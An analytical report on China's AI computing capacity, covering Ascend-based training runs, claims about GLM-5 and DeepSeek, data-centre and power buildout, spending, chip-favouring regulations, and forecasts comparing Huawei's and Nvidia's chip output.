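Claims that a model "runs on Chinese chips" can refer to pretraining, post-training or inference, which involve very different amounts of work. Pretraining builds a model from an enormous body of text and is the hardest test of a cluster. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, changes an existing model, while inference uses a model without changing it.

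The best-documented pretraining run on Ascend is also the largest that can be calculated. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), another paper by Huawei's team, describes a model with 135 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. The team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips and reports utilisation above 50%. Using six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP

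If the chips were 910Bs with about half the speed of a 910C, the run would have taken about 80 days. That is a reasonable length, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other. Dividing the model's layers into stages initially left chips idle 30% of the time, but better scheduling cut this to under 7%.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* is harder to train efficiently because it uses only 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token, so chips do less arithmetic for each piece of data they move. Chips that hold popular experts can also become overloaded while others sit idle. The trained model scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, with 81.3% against 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A smaller related model, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), gained 35% in utilisation from similar improvements.

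*Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 30% utilisation and a speed of 1.46 million tokens per second. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that speed equals 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 15% of the peak for 6,000 910Bs. The same calculation for the earlier 4,000-chip version also gives about half the published utilisation. The published figures probably include operations that this calculation leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, and may be based on a slower version of the 910B. The improvement is real either way, but the 30% figure can't be used directly in a formula that counts only six operations per parameter.

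The largest models are in China Telecom's TeleChat3-MoE series, which ranges from 105 billion to 1.119 trillion parameters. Liu and colleagues, who include Huawei engineers, state that they trained the series "end-to-end" on Ascend, using 8,192 devices for the largest model. Based on the published layer sizes, that model uses roughly 35 billion parameters per token, so despite its size it needs less arithmetic per token than *Pangu Ultra*. At 30% utilisation, 100 days of training would give about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the devices were 910Bs, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ if they were 910Cs, which is somewhat more than *Pangu Ultra* used.

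The 910 series relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, so these runs are good evidence about Huawei's designs, networks and software, but not about whether SMIC and CXMT could supply a cluster of the same size.

Training runs on other Chinese designers' chips have been much smaller. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained "entirely on China-developed AI accelerators". The team used 224 Hygon K100s and needed a lot of help from engineers at Sugon, which built the servers. Hygon's software is compatible with AMD's, which let the team use existing PyTorch code. The servers communicated over InfiniBand, a type of network that Nvidia dominates, so the quoted claim covers only the accelerators, not the whole cluster.

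### Claims about GLM-5 and DeepSeek

GLM-5 is stronger than any of these models, and some people cite it as proof that Ascend chips can train a model this strong. Its developers report average results on eight benchmarks comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

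*GLM-5* calls the model "full-stack adapted" to Chinese chips, meaning that its software was optimised for them from the kernels up to the inference frameworks. This means the model runs well on those chips. The popular claim that it was trained on them goes further than the paper does. Training it on Ascend chips would have been feasible. At the training speed reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, 6,000 910Bs would need about 226 days to process 28.5 trillion tokens, and the same number of 910Cs might need half that time. But only a statement of which chips Zhipu used for pretraining could settle the claim.

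DeepSeek's experience is the main evidence against Ascend. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This account is second-hand and doesn't give the number of chips or the reason for the failure. It also concerns one team moving to an unfamiliar platform, while Huawei's Pangu team could design its model around the chip, simulating about 10,000 possible designs to find the one that best suited it. Huawei's successes show that Ascend can train a large model, but doing so probably takes far more preparation than training on Nvidia's chips.

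*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's newer V4 models on an Ascend SuperPoD. The post-training was "full-parameter", meaning it adjusted the entire model rather than a small added part. This is a much harder test than inference because the chips must update every parameter as well as hold it. But post-training normally uses far fewer tokens than pretraining and starts from a model that already works. The paper is not evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend.

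The evidence for inference is stronger. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384, spreading the model so widely that each die held only one expert. The table compares their results with DeepSeek's service on Nvidia H800s.

| Tokens per second per accelerator | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts (prefill) | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing answers (decode) | 1,943 | 1,850 |

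Huawei's figures come from a controlled test with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's are averages from a live service, so the comparison favours Huawei. The result still suggests that careful engineering can make a 910C competitive with an H800 for running a model designed by someone else.

The next table lists the work done on Chinese chips for each model. Dashes mark missing figures.

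| Model | Work on Chinese chips | Chips | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Pretraining and post-training | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Pretraining and post-training | About 6,000 Ascends | 39 billion | – | – |
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest | All training | 8,192 Ascends | About 35 billion | – | – |
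| JuZhou 1.0 | Training an image model | 224 Hygon K100s | – | – | – |
| GLM-5 | Inference, with no proof of pretraining | – | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on unconfirmed hardware |
| DeepSeek R2 | Reported failed attempt at training | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Post-training | – | – | – | – |

### The distance to US frontier runs

Leading American labs no longer publish how much compute they use, so this comparison uses proxies. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 with 16,000 GPUs over 54 days, as Liao and colleagues note. At 40% utilisation on H100s, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the compute of the *Pangu Ultra* run. The 100,000-chip H100 example comes to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 32 times the *Pangu Ultra* figure. A run with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s for 100 days would reach 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times that figure.

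The next table shows how many chips it would take to match the H100 example in 100 days of 16-bit training, assuming 40% utilisation for Nvidia chips and 30% for Huawei chips.

| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 39,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 174,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |

If Huawei's real utilisation were 15%, the figure the simple rule gives for *Pangu Ultra MoE*, its numbers would double. Training in 8-bit formats, which the 950DT supports and the 910C doesn't, could nearly halve the 950DT's number.

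China may already have enough 910Cs to train a frontier model. At 30% utilisation, the training run would take about 450 CloudMatrix systems, fewer than half of those Huawei says it has deployed. But these systems belong to many customers in different places. A developer would have to bring hundreds of them together, or link their sites with very fast connections, and use them only for training during the run.

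A frontier training run would also need more than 20 times as many chips as the largest documented Ascend runs, which used 8,192. At the failure rate reported for the 1,024-chip system, a cluster of 240,000 Ascend 950s would have a hardware failure about every 77 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole run for 75 minutes, the cluster would lose half its time, or about 15% if recovery took 13 minutes. American labs have the same problem. Liao and colleagues put the time between link failures in a 100,000-GPU cluster at under half an hour before any protective measures. But American labs have had more practice at that scale, and with B300s they would need only about a sixth as many chips for the same run.

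## Is China building the data centres and power to run its chips?

China can supply the building and electricity for a large AI cluster much more easily than the chips. A cluster of 240,000 Ascend 950s would need about 290 megawatts, if each chip drew 600 watts and the rest of the site drew as much again. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. Both totals include ordinary data centres as well as those with AI chips. Another 20 gigawatts in China have a planned completion date, and companies have announced about 30 more.

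The Chinese figure comes from tracking over 1,000 individual facilities. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the total is uncertain. The speed of construction is easier to observe. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months. They use prefabricated modules and rarely have to wait for power, workers or local consent. The state grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years.

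### The computing hubs

The government's programme for placing data centres is called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". In 2022 about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. That year the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, named eight hubs where it wanted new data centres built.

The move west has been smaller than the name suggests. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* points out that only four of the hubs are remote: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The others are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and the western cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. In 2025 a government research institute published a ranking of provinces by data-centre capacity. Hebei, next to Beijing, ranked first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu, with Guizhou fourth and Inner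 Mongolia fifth.

That order may change. Several of the largest new projects are in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing. China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026) reports that the region could pass Beijing and Shanghai in computing capacity by 2028. Hub status brings investment and better network connections, but also targets for data centre utilisation and clean power. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* reports that data centres must get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of the decade.

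### The largest sites

| Project | Status | Planned power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab | Opened August 2026 | 2 GW | Room for 1 million |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | First part due late 2027 or early 2028 | 1 GW | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs |
| Zhipu | Announced July 2026 | 1 GW | Chinese chips only |
| Three China Mobile parks | Construction began in 2026 | 1.5 GW in total | – |
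| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | Completed July 2026 | – | 100,000 Chinese cards |
| JD Cloud and Moore Threads | Announced September 2026 | – | 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs |

Most of the power figures are for planned capacity, even at sites that have opened. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that Envision calls its campus the world's largest AI data centre by output, but the campus's 2 gigawatts is a planned total. A million accelerators would be nearly all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

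Zhipu's announcement, reported in 聯合新聞網's *京東雲以摩爾線程GPU為底座 建設十萬卡智算集群*, raises the same problem. If each chip needs 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site, a gigawatt would run about 830,000 Ascend 950PRs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 750,000 of them this year. Zhipu has probably finished all or part of a building that it will take years to fill with chips.

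More is known about DeepSeek's plan, although neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed it. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants the chips, Huawei's 950DTs, to run models, not train them. All 160,000 together would use about a fifth of the planned gigawatt and match the peak 8-bit speed of about 32,000 Nvidia B300s. Even this order could take more than a year to fill, because shortages of memory and other parts may limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026.

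The Sugon and JD Cloud clusters would each have 100,000 chips, as many as CSIS forecast for xAI's Memphis site in 2025. They would probably be slower, since the H100 outperforms even Huawei's newest chip in 8-bit calculations. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle to clusters of this size. In March Moore Threads sold a cluster for 660 million yuan, and industry observers guessed that it had about 10,000 cards. At that price, 100,000 cards would cost roughly $1 billion, about a twelfth of what Tencent spent on capital projects in one quarter.

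### Spending

China's internet companies sharply increased their capital spending in 2026. Associated Press' *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026) reports that Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan from April to June. Alibaba spent another 50.5 billion yuan in the next three months. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent more from July to September than in all of 2025.

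ByteDance is the largest spender, but it is a private company and the reports about it conflict. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* gives a 2026 budget of more than 200 billion yuan. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) describes discussions of spending up to US$70 billion. It is a Bloomberg report, and its headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Both reports rely on unnamed people, and ByteDance could revise its plans every quarter.

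The state telecom companies are cutting their total budgets while moving money from phone networks to computing. etnet's *中移動去年少賺1%遜預期，惟派息反增獲大行唱好，中資電訊股可以點揀？* (2026) gives their plans for the year. The dollar figures in the table use about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Capital spending, billion yuan | Billion dollars | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Full year, planned | 200 to 500 | 30 to 70 | Mostly AI infrastructure |
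| Alibaba | April–September | 118 | 18 | Not separated |
| Tencent | July–September | 81 | 12 | Not separated |
| China Mobile | Full year, planned | 137 | 20 | Up 62% |
| China Telecom | Full year, planned | 73 | 11 | Up 26% |
| China Unicom | Full year, planned | 50 | 7 | Over 35% of the total |

China Mobile plans to buy more than 100 billion yuan of AI computing infrastructure in 2027 and expects its AI computing capacity to double in each of the next two years (Li, 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*).

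Everlyn and colleagues put the combined spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at $20 billion in the second quarter. A full year at that rate, plus ByteDance's $30 to $70 billion, would total $110 to $150 billion. The four largest American spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, five to seven times as much, which is a much wider gap than the one in data-centre power.

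Government figures are in a similar range. The NDRC has cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan ($593 billion) of investment in the national computing network from 2026 to 2030, or about $119 billion a year. etnet's *傳內地擬投入2萬億人幣建數據中心，電訊三寶逆市造好可以點部署？* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report on a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with state companies running most of them. The two figures probably overlap with each other and with the company budgets, so adding them would count some projects twice.

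Building data centres is cheaper in China, which Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) attributes to lower labour, component and construction costs and to state subsidies. But chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, and Huawei's give less computing power per dollar than Nvidia's. China's lower building costs therefore narrow its gap with the US in buildings more than in computing power.

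### Rules that favour Chinese chips

Beijing uses its influence over this spending to create customers for Chinese chips, but it has changed course several times:

- In late 2025 regulators told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*, reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Officials would decide case by case on the rest.
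- In January 2026 the government told technology companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200. It also considered making H200 buyers purchase a set share of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.
- In May it banned imports of some Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* reports.
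- The draft plan reported in June would require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips.
- In September the industry ministry signalled that it would let companies buy a new Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*.

The reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres could cover a large part of the market, because most Chinese data centres have received some public money. But James, in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*, notes that the government never published the rule, and Reuters' sources didn't know whether it applied nationwide. Private companies have more freedom, but they are also under pressure to use Chinese chips. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that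 ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly because Beijing wants it to.

Orders placed after Beijing relaxed the pressure suggest that many buyers still prefer Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million of the new cards, although only about a tenth of the orders could be filled. Companies often order more than they need when they expect to receive only a fraction, so real demand may be much lower than 3 million.

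As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, these rules mostly affect who gets the chips. They can also temporarily reduce China's computing power if a data centre gives up Nvidia chips and has to wait for Chinese ones. The 2025 guidance stopped some projects before construction began, including one in the northwest that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

Local governments can also make Chinese chips more attractive by discounting electricity. According to ChinaTalk, officials in western China are eager to offer favourable power arrangements. How much a discount helps depends on how large the electricity bill is compared with the cost of the chips.

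### Does cheap power make up for weaker chips?

The table compares a hypothetical American company running 100,000 Nvidia B300s with a Chinese company that wants the same computing power from Ascend 950PRs. It uses peak 8-bit speeds of 5 PFLOPS for the B300 and 0.804 PFLOPS for the first 950PR card. It assumes that each site draws twice the rated power of its accelerators all year, with an illustrative electricity price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and chip prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $12,000 for the 950PR. The last column assumes 40% utilisation for Nvidia and 30% for Huawei.

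| | 100,000 B300s | Ascend 950PRs with equal peak speed | Ascend 950PRs with equal useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 622,000 | 829,000 |
| Site power | 280 MW | 746 MW | 995 MW |
| Electricity a year | 2.5 TWh | 6.5 TWh | 8.7 TWh |
| Electricity cost a year | $147 million | $392 million | $523 million |
| Cost of the accelerators | $4.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |

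At equal peak speed, the Ascend site needs 466 megawatts more than the B300 site, which costs about $245 million a year. Cheaper electricity can offset this. Global Times cites a report that data centres in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, pay a third of Beijing's electricity price. At those prices, an Ascend site in Hohhot would use 2.7 times as much power as a B300 site in Beijing but pay slightly less for it. Nvidia's Rubin is harder to match, because the Ascend chips alone would draw six to seven times as much power as Rubin chips with the same total peak speed.

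But electricity is a small part of the total cost. The Ascends in the second column cost $3.5 billion more than the B300s, and even free electricity would take almost nine years to save that much. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity makes up about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI data centre. The NDRC justified its western hubs by saying that electricity could be 70% of operating costs. Both figures could be right, because operating costs leave out the building and the chips.

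A power subsidy for Chinese chips would therefore help a company that has to choose among them, or one deciding between an Ascend and a much weaker Nvidia chip. If China could legally buy a B300, the subsidy would do little to offset the price difference.

### Why power can't replace missing chips

The Ascend site in the second column would need more than four fifths of the 950PRs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the one in the last column would need more than all of them. But all 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected this year, including the 950DTs, would need only about 1.3 gigawatts at 600 watts each, or around 5% of China's existing data-centre capacity. Even at twice that power, they would need only around 10%.

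Operators can't get much more out of each chip by giving it more power. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of the clock speed. Running a chip 10% faster takes about a third more power, and the cooling system has to remove the extra heat. The faster clock adds almost no speed when the chip is waiting for data from memory, as it often is when generating a model's answers.

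Abundant power still helps China because it lets companies keep old accelerators running after newer ones arrive, and lets Huawei sell chips that would be too power-hungry for a crowded grid. It would matter more if American companies had more chips than they could power, since China could then close part of the gap while they waited for electricity. For now, more power doesn't help SMIC make more working dies or CXMT make more HBM.

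### Empty racks and scattered chips

Some of the capacity China has built is idle. ChinaTalk cites a state newspaper's account of an AI computing centre more than 20 km outside a western city. Less than half of its racks had servers, and those servers ran at less than 30% of capacity, so the site was doing under 15% of the work it had room for. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction.

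Local ambition explains much of this. Poorer provinces built computing centres as they had once built property, expecting tenants to follow. But skilled operators were scarce in the west, and many eastern companies didn't want to move work that needs quick responses so far away. In March 2026 another state newspaper found that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose servers, which are of little use for AI.

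China can have empty data centres and a shortage of AI computing at the same time. Everlyn and colleagues explain that Chinese operators built their industry for many small customers, while American operators built for a few very large ones. In a rack of 64 Ascend 950s, the accelerators alone draw at least 38 kilowatts. A hall designed for ordinary servers may lack the power connections and cooling for rows of these racks, so it can stay half empty while ByteDance looks for more space.

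The worst examples are also getting old. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* reports that China processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier. Demand on that scale has probably filled many of the usable AI servers that stood idle in 2024, but it can't fill centres with the wrong chips or poor connections. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties are still competing for new projects. Beijing now requires large projects to get national approval before construction.

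### What official computing totals leave out

Chinese companies and officials usually state computing capacity in exaFLOPS (EFLOPS), often without giving the number format. RCR Wireless' *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending* (2026) reports a total of 45 EFLOPS for China Unicom. The number of H100s this represents depends on which of the H100's peak speeds one divides it by:

| Number format | H100s needed for 45 EFLOPS |
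|---|---|
| 8-bit, sparse | 11,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 23,000 |
| 16-bit, dense | 46,000 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 670,000 |

The same problem affects CSIS's comparison of China's national computing network with the leading American labs. The network aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, while CSIS put the labs at 8,840 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, a thirtyfold gap. The American figure uses the H100's sparse 8-bit speed. If the Chinese target is for dense 16-bit operations, the gap on the same basis is about sevenfold. Neither ratio is reliable unless the Chinese government says which format it used.

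Even a correct total would include many chips that a single training run couldn't use, because most are serving customers. Li Bin, who designed Sugon 8000, says it could handle 5 to 10% of China's token demand. Based on the March figure, that is 810 to 1,620 tokens per second per card, which is plausible compared with Huawei's tests of the 910C. Serving the whole country would then take one to two million such cards, and more as demand grows.

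The remaining chips are spread among many owners and places. China Mobile has several clusters of 10,000 cards each, according to EconoTimes' *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (2026). A national platform now connects to about 70% of China's AI computing and can send jobs to centres with spare capacity. Sending jobs this way works well for answering users' requests or training small models, but it doesn't make ten distant clusters work as one large one.

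Distance is part of the reason. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, thousands of times longer than the extra delay between servers in CloudMatrix 384. This rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites. Data parallelism is possible, but a full update for a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is 2 terabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send over an 800-gigabit-per-second link.

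A few large sites could install dozens of these links or exchange updates less often. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres, though it thinks doing so at scale would require better ways for sites to keep working without waiting for one another. Hundreds of small centres with different brands of chip would be much harder to combine.

The size of the largest clusters is therefore a better guide to China's training capacity than any national total. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business. That is about six times as many as Huawei's largest documented runs used, but the chip count alone doesn't show how much computation the training used.

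## How much AI computing power does China produce compared with the United States?

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. Chinese companies have access to a larger share of the world's AI computing power than China produces, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. By the broadest count, they had access to about 14% of it in early 2026.

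### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits how many chips it can finish. The model adds up the number of chips that each source of HBM can support. Logic dies are easier to get. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The last column of the table below counts an Ascend 950 as 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as 0.8.

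| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile of Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei still makes the older 910C because the stockpiled memory doesn't fit its newer chip, the 950DT. The stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, and the smaller version of the 950DT needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes each.

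Chinese HBM supports only about 14% of the total, and that estimate may be too high, given how late CXMT's production has been. If no 950DTs with Chinese HBM are ready this year, and all the 950PRs are the slower 28-core version, Huawei's output falls to about 685,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's revenue forecast gives a rough check on production estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to grow 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. This is close to the 66% growth in computing power implied by Epoch AI's figure of 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. But $12 billion for 1.5 million chips is $8,000 each, well below the 950PR's September price of about $12,000. Huawei may have agreed lower prices earlier in the year, or planned to sell fewer chips.

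### Why the main limit shifts by 2028

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, leaving out the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggling. Huawei's output would then be about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia's would be nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

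The model splits this gap into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in usable HBM depends on how many wafers each side's suppliers devote to HBM and how much functioning memory reaches finished chips. It shrinks as CXMT adds wafers and improves its yields. Timing assumptions also make 2026 look especially bad. In the model, CXMT reaches 30,000 HBM wafers a month only at the end of the year and a chip takes five months to finish, which together cut Huawei's 2026 output by a factor of four.

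Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows partly because its chips get faster and partly because Nvidia and Huawei make different choices about memory. Huawei's 950DT, with 96 gigabytes, provides about 5.3 H100-equivalents per thousand gigabytes. Its successor, the 960, is twice as fast but has three times the memory, so the figure falls to about 3.5. Nvidia's figure rises from about 9 on the B300 to 31 on Rubin, and would reach about 37 on Rubin Ultra, a later version that Epoch AI assumes will have 256 gigabytes.

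As long as HBM is scarce, launching the 960DT early won't increase Huawei's total computing power, because each 960DT uses as much memory as three 96-gigabyte 950DTs but provides only as much computing power as two.

The 2028 result also depends on Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia hasn't finished designing. Reports of its memory range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Its computing power per gigabyte would be about five times the 960's if it has a terabyte and twice Rubin's speed, or 13 times if it has 192 gigabytes and Rubin's speed.

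Huawei looks better on memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating answers. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's total bandwidth rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

### More smuggling, or more Chinese memory by 2030

Smuggling could raise Huawei's output a great deal, but it would still be far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Even at $15 per gigabyte, a low price for the grey market, the memory would cost over $40 billion, roughly 300 times the value of the smuggled HBM in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei. The case also assumes that Huawei could get enough logic dies and packaging for all these chips.

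Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 relies on Chinese factories instead. It assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than the world's leading chip designers sold in 2025 but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

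Epoch AI had to guess the Ascend 980's specifications for this calculation, and Huawei has since published preliminary figures. The chip's 8-bit speed is about a tenth lower than the guess implies, which would reduce the total to roughly 11 to 16 million. Its 4-bit speed is 75% higher than Epoch AI assumed.

### McGuire's and Grunewald's forecasts

McGuire reached a similar conclusion for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025. He multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the chips' performance, using two cases for Huawei.

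| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The shares of 5%, 4% and 2% come from the high case, which McGuire considered very aggressive. In his median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. Epoch AI's later estimates of Huawei's production match his high case for 2025 and fall halfway between the two cases for 2026. McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's production is therefore probably too low, but doubling it adds only a percentage point or two to Huawei's share.

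McGuire also predicted that Chinese demand would grow faster than domestic supply, and so far it has. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that China was processing about 500 trillion tokens a day by September, up from 140 trillion in March. By comparison, Huawei's computing output is growing by about two thirds over a full year.

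Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire AI computing power equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, including imports, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 8-bit speeds, 320,000 B300s equal about 810,000 H100s. The table divides this total by source.

| Source | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported Nvidia H200s | 60% | 490,000 |
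| Ascends made in China | 25% | 200,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries | 15% | 120,000 |

The actual mix looks very different from what Grunewald expected. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counted about 250,000 H200s made for China before Nvidia reportedly moved the production capacity to Rubin. By May, Jensen Huang was saying Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. The 950PRs alone would provide nearly twice the computing power that Grunewald expected from all Chinese-made Ascends. He foresaw that HBM would limit Huawei, but Huawei got around part of that limit by making a chip that doesn't need HBM.

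### Other Chinese and American chips

Huawei and Nvidia are only proxies for their countries' AI chip industries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips that Chinese designers had sold by early 2026, though some of its counts stop in mid-2025.

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
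| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 22,000 |

Huawei's Chinese rivals have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei but provide only 23% of the computing power, because their chips are much slower. Epoch AI similarly puts Huawei's share at about 80%, which implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers in 2026. Cambricon could raise this total, since it aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026 after selling about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025.

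The American total is growing too. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was double the previous quarter's shipments and nearly twice what all Chinese designers will make this year. If Broadcom ships as many from October to December, Google will have received the equivalent of at least 5 million H100s in nine months.

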